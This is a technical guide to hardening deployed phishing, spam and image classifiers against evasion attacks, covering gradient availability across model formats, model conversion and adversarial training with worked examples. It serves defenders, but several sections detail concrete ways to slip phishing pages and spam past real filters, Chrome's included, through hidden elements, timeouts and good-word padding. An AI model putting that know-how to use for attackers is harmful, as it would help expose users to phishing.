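# Hardening deployed classifiers against adversarial inputs, with and without gradients

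## Background: attacks on classifiers and what hardening means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as phishing pages and legitimate ones, using rules learned from labelled examples. Developers usually test it on inputs nobody has tampered with, but once deployed it also receives inputs from people who profit from its mistakes and will alter what they send until it makes one. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes an input at prediction time, without changing the trained model, so that the model gives the wrong answer. The altered input is an *adversarial example* if its true label has not changed. A phishing page edited to pass as legitimate is an adversarial example if it still steals passwords, but not if the edits removed its password form. Hardening a classifier means making such attacks fail more often or require more resources, while keeping the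 classifier accurate on ordinary inputs.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples by their similarity to the original input under some measure of distance. Similarity is a stand-in, often a convenient one, for having the same correct label, but neither guarantees the other. Attacks need not be subtle. According to Google (2023), people trying to evade the text classifiers in Gmail, YouTube and Google Play use homoglyphs (characters that look like other characters), invisible characters and keyword stuffing.

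### A phishing filter in service

The phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser is a good running example because part of it runs on the user's own machine. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, worked out its design from three years of Chrome's source code. The browser periodically downloads two models, each with its own thresholds. One model scores a page's content (its address, HTML structure and words), and the other scores its appearance. When the user opens a page, Chrome extracts the features, computes the scores and compares them with the thresholds.

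When Chrome's local model gives a page a score over the threshold, Chrome sends data about the page to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which runs a heavier classification. Chrome warns the user only if that second check also finds phishing. Daniel Rubery, a Chromium developer, explained this in a mailing-list reply to Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025), in *How visual model in client-side detection works?*. His reply corrects the reading of Pourmohamad and colleagues, who took a score over the threshold to trigger a warning directly. An attacker can therefore avoid the warning by getting a low score from the local model, because the second check then does not run.

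The arithmetic of the content model is simple enough to follow by hand, at least in the version that Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, attacked. It had 2,130 rules built on 995 features. A rule counts only if the page has all of that rule's features, and each rule carries a weight, positive if it points towards phishing and negative if it points away. The model adds up the weights, plus a constant, to get a sum x, and turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

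score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

A score of 0.5 or more means phishing, which happens when x is zero or more. For example, a hypothetical page whose weights add up to 0.4 scores 0.60, so the filter flags it. The attacker then adds a hidden HTML element that satisfies one more rule, with a weight of −0.9. The sum falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the page passes but looks the same to visitors. Lei and colleagues automated this sort of editing. Their attacks succeeded on every page they tried, took less than a second per page on average, and did not change how the pages looked or worked.

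### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who may change anything can always fool the classifier, so any claim about robustness must state a limit on the changes. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make, and a *norm* is the rule for measuring it. The two most common norms in the literature are L∞, the largest change to any single feature, and L2, the straight-line length of the whole change.

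A toy filter with two features shows the difference. The first feature is the share of a page's links that lead to other sites, and the second is the share of its words that are typical of legitimate pages. The filter computes x = 4 × (first feature) − 3 × (second feature) − 1. A phishing page with features (0.60, 0.30) gets x = 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so the filter flags it. Suppose the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second, each by 0.08.

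- Under L∞ the size of this change is 0.08, the larger of two equal numbers.
- Under L2 it is √(0.08² + 0.08²), or about 0.113.

The new page, (0.52, 0.38), has x = −0.06 and a score just under 0.49. It gets through, so the filter fails on this page at an L∞ budget of 0.08. An L2 budget of the same size restricts the attacker more. The most damaging change it allows lowers the first feature by 0.064 and raises the second by 0.048, which reduces the score only to 0.52, so the filter still flags the page.

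These norms suit images well. The usual benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allows an L∞ change of 8/255, so each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on its 255-step scale. The norms suit web pages poorly, because an attacker cannot increase a domain's age by an arbitrary amount overnight, and a security certificate is either present or missing.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, therefore measured the attacker's budget in effort. One unit is an edit that a phisher can make within a day, such as tidying up suspicious links, while changing a domain's age or traffic takes four or eight units. They trained four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to the tree ensemble XGBoost, on a public set of 11,055 websites with 30 features each. For each phishing site a classifier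 detected, they searched for the edits that would evade detection with the least effort. The median was 2 units for all four classifiers, and between 82% and 96% of the edits, depending on the model, were to only three features. Switching models while keeping the same features thus made evasion little harder, even though the test favored the classifiers by letting the attacker only remove signs of phishing, not add signs of legitimacy.

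An attacker who finds an adversarial change to a page's features must still make that change on the real page. In a case study, *CaFA* (2025) computed such a change for a real phishing page and used it to guide edits to the page's address and HTML. The detector accepted the edited page, which still worked and looked the same as the original.

Other attacks fall outside any budget on the features. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues studied detectors that photograph a page and compare its logo with those of known brands. One of these detectors takes its picture after about two seconds. When the researchers made the logo appear so slowly that only a quarter of it was visible by then, the detection rate of two leading systems fell from 100% to 0%. Similarly, Chrome's filter abandons the classification if extracting certain features takes longer than half a second, and Pourmohamad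 and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could get past it by putting an excessive number of HTML elements on a page.

### The input gradient and the weight gradient

The toy attack lowered one feature and raised the other, and with only two features those directions were easy to see. When a classifier has a thousand features, an attacker needs a method for finding the directions, usually the gradient.

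Training and attack both start from the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For a phishing page with score p, a standard loss is −ln p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. A gradient is a list of the loss's slopes, one for each adjustable quantity. The sign of each slope shows which direction of adjustment raises the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss changes.

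The *input gradient* measures how the loss changes with each feature when the model is held fixed. In the toy filter it equals (p − 1) times the weights, or −0.378 × (4, −3), which is about (−1.51, 1.13). To raise the loss, an attacker follows the signs, lowering the first feature and raising the second. Under an L∞ budget, the best attack on a filter this simple moves every feature the full allowed distance in the direction of the sign of its gradient, which gives the −0.08 and +0.08 in the attack above.

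The *weight gradient* measures how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters while the page stays fixed. Here it equals (p − 1) times the features, or −0.378 × (0.60, 0.30), about (−0.23, −0.11). Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient, which in this case raises both. One full step takes them from (4, −3) to about (4.23, −2.89) and raises the page's score from 0.62 to 0.66.

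Both gradients come from the same loss. An attacker uses only the input gradient, since they cannot retrain someone else's filter, and ordinary training uses only the weight gradient. The standard hardening method needs the input gradient to make adversarial examples and the weight gradient to train the model on them, but many deployed models provide neither.

### What the attacker can see

A *white-box attack* uses the model's internals: its structure, its weights and, where they exist, its gradients. A *black-box attack* uses only the model's outputs. White-box attacks are realistic against Chrome because it sends its models to every user's machine. Chromium's source code handles the visual model as a TFLite file, a format for running models on phones and other devices. Outsiders can see only the outputs of the server-side check behind it, so they are limited to black-box attacks there.

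Hiding a classifier's internals offers limited protection. Lei and colleagues succeeded every time against the content model even when they could see only the score. An older paper by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describes an attack that needs only the filter's verdict on whether a message is spam. They trained two filters on half a million labelled Hotmail messages; like Chrome's content model, each amounted to a list of weights and a threshold. The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, then removes words from the legitimate one and adds words from the spam until the verdict changes. This leaves two messages, one word apart, on either side of the threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is barely spam and records each word that changes the verdict to legitimate. A refined version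 of the search finds the words with the strongest effect. Adding 30 of them got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

Without any feedback from the filter, an attacker could get spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, provided the words were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. This kind of attack still works. *PhishSigma++* (2026) reports that padding phishing messages with harmless text made detectors that rely heavily on an email's wording perform far worse.

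An attacker can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Lei and colleagues tried their altered pages on Bitdefender's TrafficLight, a commercial phishing detector, with no knowledge of how it worked, and up to 81.25% evaded detection. Attacks developed with gradients can therefore be tried on models that have none. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradient steps on one spam filter to find useful words and then tries those words on others, including a decision tree.

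Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. NIST recounts one of their cases, in which they looked through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A white-box gradient attack therefore probably assumes more skill than the average phisher has. It is useful to a defender as a worst-case test, but it is a poor substitute for testing the simple tricks that phishers are known to use.

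### Two families of defence, and how to read their results

*Adversarial training* retrains the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples generated against it. *Input defences* leave the model unchanged and transform, randomise or screen its inputs.

Two figures describe the result of either. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right after a stated attack has altered them within a stated budget. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. At the same rate of false alarms, one of Lowd and Meek's spam filters missed 31% less spam than the other. But two words as strong as its most extreme one would have been enough to get a typical blocked message past it, compared with eight for the less accurate filter. Which filter was safer depended on whether the attacker could find those words.

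For the same reason, a robustness figure can't be interpreted without knowing which attack was used. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) attacked several neural spam filters by altering 3% of the words in a collection of emails. They chose the words by how strongly an LSTM filter (a network that reads text in sequence) associated each one with spam. Three of the filters scored as follows.

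| Filter | Clean accuracy | Words replaced by an unknown token | Words deleted | Words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 55.38% | 65.35% | 96.34% |
| Convolutional network | 98.90% | 88.82% | 77.58% | 97.14% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 76.32% | 80.49% | 97.42% |

The LSTM filter's accuracy under attack can truthfully be reported as either 96% or 55%. The ranking of models also changes with the attack. The convolutional network beats the attention model by 12 points when the attacker replaces words but loses to it by 3 when the attacker deletes them.

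The budget matters as much. In the phishing test by Allagan and colleagues, with all 30 features available, 31% of the detected phishing sites could get through with a budget of one unit. Of the sites that could get through at all, at least half needed no more than two units.

A figure reported with both can still overstate robustness if the attack was weak. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a re-test of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness, so an average can hide the most effective attack.

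## Checking what the deployed model file allows

Adversarial training and the strongest attack tests both use gradients, so a team that wants to harden a classifier first has to check whether it can compute gradients with its copy of the model. Developers often deploy a different file from the one they trained. They train the model in a framework such as PyTorch or Keras and save a *training checkpoint*, which they can still differentiate and train further. They then export an *inference file*, a smaller and faster version meant only for making predictions. The visual half of Chrome's phishing filter, for example, uses an inference file in TFLite format.

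When developers call such a format "non-differentiable", they may mean any of three problems, each with its own remedies. The model may be a step function, which has no useful gradient. It may be a smooth function stored in a file that doesn't support computing gradients. Or the team may have no file, only access to a prediction service.

### Why a gradient can be missing

Tree ensembles, such as XGBoost models and random forests, are step functions. Each tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a fixed number, and the ensemble adds or averages these numbers. For example, suppose a filter has two small trees:

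- One adds 0.9 if more than 55% of a page's links lead to other sites, and subtracts 0.6 otherwise.
- The other subtracts 0.7 if more than 35% of the page's words are typical of legitimate pages, and adds 0.2 otherwise.

The phishing page from the toy filter, with features (0.60, 0.30), has a sum of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which gives a score of 0.75. Moving either feature by 0.01 doesn't change the score, so an input gradient of exactly zero is correct, but it doesn't show that a threshold is nearby. If the attacker lowers the share of outside links by 0.06, the sum drops to −0.4 and the score to 0.40, and the page gets through.

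Converting the file to another format can't recover a useful gradient, because the slope of the XGBoost ensemble's output with respect to the features is zero. The term "gradient boosting" is misleading here because it refers to the slope of the loss with respect to that output, which the training program uses to build the next tree.

A neural network exported to TFLite usually computes a smooth function, and its weights are in the file, but the interpreter that runs it computes only predictions. TensorFlow normally finds gradients by recording each operation on a "tape" and then working backwards through the record. In *How to include TFLite inference in a gradient tape*, a developer posting as christian-westbrook put a TFLite model in the middle of such a recording and asked for the gradient of the loss with respect to an image. TensorFlow returned None, Python's marker for a missing value.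 The interpreter probably does its arithmetic outside TensorFlow, so the tape has no record of the steps between image and prediction. None therefore means that the software has no way to compute a gradient that may well exist, not that the gradient is zero.

A customer of a remote prediction service sends an input and receives a label or a score. They can't compute gradients or update weights, even if the model is an ordinary neural network whose owner could do both.

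When only predictions are available, nudging an input can show whether the model is smooth. The toy filter from the background section gives the page at (0.60, 0.30) a loss of 0.4741. Raising the first feature by 0.001 reduces the loss to 0.4726. Dividing the change by 0.001 gives a slope of about −1.51, which matches the input gradient from earlier. The same nudge doesn't change the two-tree filter's loss, so the slope there is zero. The test needs scores with enough decimals. This nudge moves the toy filter's score only from 0.6225 to 0.6234, so a service that rounds to two places would return 0.62 both times.

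Nudging can replace the gradient, but it takes an extra prediction for every feature at each step. That is practical for a phishing detector with 30 features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attack of 400 steps would need about 60 million predictions. Query-based attacks use shortcuts to reduce this number, but an attacker who can compute the gradient directly from the model needs only one forward and one backward calculation per step.

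### Quantised networks and the straight-through estimator

Many inference files contain *quantised* networks, in which the exporter has replaced decimal numbers with small whole numbers, usually one of 256 values, to save memory and time. The file also holds a scale s and a zero point z for converting between the two:

stored number = round(w / s) + z, limited to the allowed range

recovered weight = s × (stored number − z)

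With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128, a weight of 0.437 is quantised to 22 + 128 = 150. Converting it back gives 0.44, a rounding error of 0.003. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) evaded an image filter on Android phones with the help of a converted copy. Their paper, *Breaking SafetyCore*, stresses that quantisation is not a security mechanism, because anyone with the file can rebuild approximate weights this way.

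The effect on gradients depends on what the network rounds. If it rounds only its weights, they are fixed numbers at prediction time, so the score still changes smoothly with the input and the input gradient exists as usual. If it also rounds the values passed between layers, the score changes in tiny steps as the input changes, and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Training has the same problem with rounded weights, because rounding cancels any small adjustment to them.

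The usual remedy is the *straight-through estimator*. The program rounds as normal when it computes the prediction, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the number unchanged, which gives the rounding step a slope of 1 instead of 0.

For example, a model might have a single weight, w = 0.43, which it rounds to the nearest tenth before use. The loss is the squared distance between the rounded weight and 1.

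1. The weight rounds to 0.4, so the loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to the rounded weight is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2.
3. The true slope with respect to w is −1.2 × 0 = 0, so ordinary training would stop here.
4. The straight-through estimate is −1.2 × 1 = −1.2. With a step size of 0.05, training raises w by 0.06 to 0.49. This rounds to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.25.

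The next step raises w to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, so the loss stays the same. The step after that raises w to 0.59, which rounds to 0.6. The training program also keeps the unrounded weight so that small steps can add up until they cross a rounding boundary.

The estimate gives a useful direction but not an exact slope. At w = 0.43, it predicts that an increase of 0.01 will lower the loss, but the loss doesn't change. With 256 levels, the gaps are usually much smaller than in this example, but a defender who makes adversarial examples with the estimator should still run them through the quantised model to see which ones work there. The defender also needs a separate test of whether a hardened network stays robust after it is quantised.

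### What common formats support

The table shows what a defender can expect from common formats. "Convert" means turning the file back into a trainable model, "distil" means training a new network to copy the original model's answers, and "wrap" means adding a defence around the model.

| Format | Input gradients | Weight updates | Routes open to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch or Keras checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Adversarial training |
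| ONNX | Not from the ordinary runtime | Only with training packages that Microsoft has deprecated | Find the checkpoint, convert, distil, wrap |
| TFLite, now LiteRT | Not from the interpreter | Only if the developer built in a training function | Find the checkpoint, convert, distil, wrap |
| Core ML (Apple) | Not from the prediction interface | Only if the developer exported the model as updatable | Find the checkpoint, distil, wrap; conversion depends on the model |
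| XGBoost, or scikit-learn trees | None of any use, because the model is a step function | By refitting or adding trees | Gradient-free methods, distil, wrap |
| scikit-learn logistic regression or support vector classifier | Yes, through a toolkit | By refitting | Refit on adversarial examples, wrap |
| Remote API | No | Only if the supplier offers a fine-tuning service | Ask the supplier, distil if the contract allows, wrap |

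The Core ML entries are the least certain. Support for updating depends on the type of model, so a team with a Core ML file should test whether it can be updated before making plans that rely on updating it.

Toolkits have their own requirements. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library first developed by IBM, contains ready-made attacks and defences. Its list of supported frameworks includes PyTorch, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost, but not TFLite, ONNX or Core ML. ART's adversarial training requires a classifier with "loss gradients" (*art.defences.trainer* page), meaning the input gradient (*art.estimators* page). ART's connectors for PyTorch and Keras provide this gradient and a training function, so a checkpoint from either framework meets the requirement.

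Whether a scikit-learn file qualifies depends on the model inside it. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* page lists a loss gradient for logistic regression and support vector classifiers, but only the loss for decision trees, random forests and other tree ensembles. By default, scikit-learn starts from scratch each time it fits a model, so fitting even logistic regression on small batches of adversarial examples would erase what it learned from earlier batches. It is safer to generate the examples first, add them to the full training set and refit once.

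For any other model, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a black-box connector that needs little more than a prediction function. A team can use it to attack a TFLite file or a remote service with query-based methods, and to add input defences. The connector does not support training, so the team can't use it for adversarial training.

TFLite's own tools can update a model's weights only if developers add functions for training, saving and restoring them before converting the model. Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* explains that a file typically has a single function, for making predictions. In Google's example, a classifier of clothing photographs reached a loss of 0.230 after 100 passes through the training data, and another 50 passes over the same photographs after conversion lowered it to 0.198. The training function in this example returns only the loss, so the converted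 model could train on adversarial examples from elsewhere but could not supply the input gradient for making them. Each new interpreter starts with the original weights, so an app that hardens its model this way goes back to the unhardened version unless it restores the saved weights.

ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks, and ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's program for running them. ONNX Runtime's *Prepare for training* describes tools that take an ordinary ONNX model and build a version with loss and gradient calculations added, which the device can then train. But according to the version 1.20.0 notes on Microsoft's *Releases* page, all the training packages are deprecated and 1.19.2 was the last version with them. ONNX Runtime still has a page presenting on-device training as a simple option, so a team could easily plan around software that Microsoft has stopped publishing.

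A file's extension is only a first clue to whether the model allows gradient calculations. Guyomard and colleagues list TorchScript, an export format for PyTorch models, as supporting them without conversion, but found no converter for ExecuTorch, a newer PyTorch format for phones. The quickest check is to load the file, request the gradient of the loss for one real input, and see whether the result is a list of ordinary numbers, all zeros or nothing.

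### Recovering gradients from mobile models

Google supports converting PyTorch and TensorFlow models to LiteRT, but converting them back takes other tools. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested such tools on 244 TFLite models from Android apps published in 2021 and 2022. Existing tools converted only 16 (6.6%) into PyTorch models with working gradients. The researchers' own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%).

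Most of the obstacles were problems of software compatibility rather than of the models' mathematics. PyTorch does not compute gradients for 8-bit whole numbers, so REOM uses the stored scale and zero point to turn quantised weights back into decimals. It also replaces operations designed for phones with equivalent standard ones. Custom and discontinued operations were harder, because no fixed list of equivalents can cover them. For these, REOM searches for a standard operation with a similar name and accepts it if its outputs stay close to the original's on 100 random inputs. This worked for 6 of the 24 models with such operations, and the other 18 were REOM's only failures. All 24 converted when the researchers loosened the closeness test enough, but they warn that the resulting models may not behave like the originals.

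In most of the accepted conversions, the converted model's output differed from the original's by less than 0.1% of the output range. Eight of nine converted image classifiers had accuracy within half a percentage point of the original's. The accuracy of the ninth, a classifier of cassava plant diseases, fell from 93.12% to 91.76%. The approach also worked on another format, Caffe2, where it raised successful conversions from two in ten to nine in ten. These rates apply to the models and software of the time, and Zhou and colleagues expect that such a tool will need frequent updates as formats change.

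Zhou and colleagues then compared two ways of attacking the nine classifiers. In the first, which earlier researchers had used, they made adversarial examples on a *surrogate*, a similar model with gradients, and then tried them on the real target. In the second, they made the examples on the converted copy of the target. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

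In the headline result, attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time with the converted copy, up from 10.23% with the surrogate, even though the changes to the images were a hundredth of the size (an L2 budget of 0.01 instead of 1.0). Both figures come from one classifier of everyday objects, which was the easiest of the nine models to fool at the small budget. On the other eight, attacks with the same small budget succeeded between 0.6% and 72% of the time. It is more informative to compare the two methods at an equal budget of 1.0, where attacks through the converted copy succeeded 96% to 100% of the time across all nine models, against 2% to 41% for attacks through surrogates.

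Leaving out the gradient interface thus does little to protect a model on users' devices, including iPhones. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked models in real apps, including "gray-box" models, whose workings are only partly visible. Zhou and colleagues suggest making conversion harder by splitting a model across several files or disguising the names of its operations, though this makes the model somewhat slower or increases its memory use. Custom operations already blocked REOM in 18 cases. These measures only delay an attacker, because the classifier still makes the same mistakes on the same altered inputs, and an attacker may find them through queries or surrogates.

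Defenders can recover gradients by the same method, which makes their tests much more realistic. The insect classifier gets 96.48% of ordinary test images right. At a budget of 1.0, the surrogate attack fooled it on 23.89% of those images, which implies a robust accuracy of about 73%. The attack through the converted copy fooled it on 96.27%, which leaves less than 4%. A team that tested only with surrogates would have greatly overestimated its model's robustness.

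### Choosing a route

The training checkpoint is the best starting point because it provides the original weights and exact gradients, and it usually comes with the code for training and exporting the model. A team should ask for it first, even if the model came from an outside supplier. Many PyTorch checkpoints contain only weights, so the team may also need the code that defines the network. The checkpoint may not match the version in service, which the team can check by running the same inputs through both models and comparing the scores. The inputs should include real borderline cases, where a small difference, say between 0.505 and 0.495, reverses the verdict. Random inputs alone are not enough because they may all score far from the decision threshold.

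If the checkpoint is lost, converting the inference file is usually the next best option for a neural network. The converted model starts with nearly the same behaviour as the deployed one, so the team does not have to train a new one from scratch. However, conversion can fail on custom operations, and exporters often merge or remove layers that make training more stable. Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions of converted models and attacked them but did not retrain any, so their results are strong evidence that conversion works for testing but weaker evidence that it works for hardening. The target of the conversion also matters, since one of the converters they examined produced TensorFlow models that could still only make predictions.

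When conversion fails, or there is no file to convert, the team can use *distillation*, which means sending the old model many inputs, recording its scores and training a new network to match them. By matching a score of 0.62, for example, the new network learns how doubtful a page was, which a plain "phishing" label would not show. Distillation works with tree ensembles and remote services as well as with inference files, although some suppliers forbid customers to train models on their outputs. The main drawback is that the new network only approximates the old model and picks up many of its mistakes.

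How much the approximation matters depends on how the team uses the new network. If the team hardens it and deploys it in place of the old model, any remaining difference affects accuracy but doesn't make the robustness tests invalid. If the team keeps the old model in service and uses the new network only to make adversarial examples for it, those examples may transfer poorly, as they did from the surrogates in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Those surrogates were related models fine-tuned on similar images, so a network distilled from the target's own scores might do better.

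Methods that need no gradients are the natural first choice for tree ensembles and the second choice for neural networks, after gradient-based methods. Some change how the training program builds the trees. Another, *black-box augmentation*, finds adversarial examples by querying the model and then retrains it with those examples added. It suits any model the team can retrain, whatever its format. But on large inputs the search needs many more predictions than a gradient attack, and it may miss weaknesses that a gradient would reveal. The team can still use the examples as a test set if it can't retrain the model.

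The last option is to wrap the model in an input defence. This requires no training data or access to the model's internals, so it may be the only choice for the customer of a remote service. The wrapper doesn't fix the model's weaknesses, though, so an attacker who gets past it can still exploit them.

Retraining also requires labelled data, which a team may have lost along with the checkpoint. The training functions in ART take inputs and labels. Adversarial training needs the correct label twice, first to find a change that pushes the model away from the right answer, and then to teach the model that the answer is still right after the change. Using the deployed model's verdicts as labels would teach the new model that every phishing page the old one missed was legitimate. If people can check only some of the labels, they should start with pages that users reported after the filter let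 them through.

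## Adversarially training a neural network

A team can use standard adversarial training if it has a training checkpoint or a converted copy of the model that it can train. The training program generates new adversarial examples for every batch because each weight update changes which input alterations most increase the model's error.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training inputs as they stand. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal, which is a low loss on the worst version of each input that the attacker could produce:

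min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the defender expects an attacker to be able to make, such as all changes with an L∞ size of at most ε. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging change to one input while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum represents the defender's search for weights that do well on those worst cases.

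If the inner maximum is low enough for an input, no change in S can fool the model on that input. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for most neural networks, so training programs approximate it with an attack, usually *projected gradient descent* (PGD). One training step then goes as follows:

1. Move each input in the batch to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
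3. Project the result back into the budget. Under L∞, this means that any feature more than ε away from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, often between three and ten.
5. Compute the loss on the final input with the original, correct label, then compute the weight gradient and update the weights.

This procedure fails on an inference file at steps 2 and 5, because the file's interpreter supplies neither input gradients nor weight gradients. A built-in training function solves only the problem at step 5, and nudging the features solves only the problem at step 2. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method that avoids step 2 for a handwritten-digit classifier, but the method still updates the weights with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

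Step 5 treats the altered input as fixed, although changing the model's weights would change the worst input. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true worst input, because the slope of the worst-case loss then equals the slope of the loss at that input. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the shortcut worked in practice for Mądry and colleagues, who found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

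### A worked example

Suppose a phishing filter has two features, weights w = (2, −1) and a constant b = 0. A phishing page, with true label +1, has features x = (0.6, 0.5). Its score, the weighted sum before any conversion to a probability, is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. A positive score means phishing, so the filter classifies the page correctly.

The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3. The loss grows as the score falls, so its gradient is negative for the first feature and positive for the second. The attacker therefore lowers the first to 0.3 and raises the second to 0.8. The score becomes 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the classifier labels the page legitimate.

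This one-step attack is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

altered input = x + ε × sign(input gradient)

For a linear filter, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Changing each feature can lower the score by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of those absolute values. Here that is 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, which lowers the score from 0.7 to −0.2.

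PGD gets to the same point in smaller steps. Suppose it starts at (0.45, 0.60) and uses steps of 0.1. The first step leads to (0.35, 0.70) and the second to (0.25, 0.80). The first coordinate is now too far from its original value of 0.6, so the projection raises it to 0.30. Any further step ends at (0.30, 0.80) again.

The program now trains on (0.3, 0.8) with the label "phishing". With the standard loss, a step size of 1 and b left at zero, the weights move to about (2.16, −0.56). The original page's score rises to 1.02, and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82. The lowest possible score is 0.20, so the filter catches this page whatever the attacker does within the budget.

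An ordinary training step of the same size, on the unaltered page, would have moved the weights to about (2.20, −0.83). The clean score would have risen to 0.90, but the attacker could have subtracted 0.91, so the attack would still have narrowly succeeded. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the weights' absolute values from 3 to 2.72, which lowered the amount the attacker could subtract, whereas ordinary training would have raised the sum to 3.03.

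The term ε‖w‖₁ also explains why tiny changes can defeat a model with many features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a linear classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, moving every value by 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%.

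Training on random changes protects a network much less than training on attacks, because random changes mostly cancel out. When the same researchers trained a neural network on digits with random changes of up to ε, FGSM fooled it 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence. Training on FGSM examples reduced the rate to 17.9%.

The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to FGSM, which is exact only for linear models. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so one large step can miss a more damaging point nearby. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

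"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD misses much more damaging inputs. For each of several images, PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points ended with similar losses. This doesn't rule out rare, more damaging points, but later tests suggest that PGD came close to finding the worst ones. The paper's CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20-step PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests hardened image classifiers with AutoAttack, lists a network from the same paper at 44.04%.

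### Choosing the settings

The budget should match what real attackers can change, and every allowed change must leave the true label intact. An attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image plain grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out, so no classifier can be robust at that budget. S can allow different amounts of change for different features. A team training a phishing detector could let the links on a page vary widely but keep the domain's age fixed, and the projection in step 3 would undo any change to the age.

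The number of steps times the step size should exceed the budget, so that the attack can reach the edge of the budget from a random start. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Larger images often get fewer steps to save time. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four classifiers for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), all trained with three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 images, the weakest had a clean accuracy of 71.0% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 42.2%. The strongest had 79.7% and 62.3%. The training attack was the same, so this 20-point difference must come from other choices. The strongest network was larger, of a different type, and trained for longer with more varied images.

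Network size matters particularly for models built for phones. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could learn to classify digits through ordinary training, but failed when trained against PGD and gave the same answer for every input. If a hardened network does this, the team should try a larger one before changing anything else.

The choice of loss affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training uses only the loss on altered inputs. TRADES, the best-known alternative, combines the loss on the clean input with a penalty for changing the answer:

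loss = (loss on clean input) + β × KL(output on clean input, output on altered input)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Before training, the filter in the worked example gives the clean page a phishing probability of 0.67 and the altered page 0.45. The divergence is about 0.096, so with β = 3 the penalty adds 0.29 to a clean loss of 0.40. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so a team with few labels can also compute it on unlabelled inputs.

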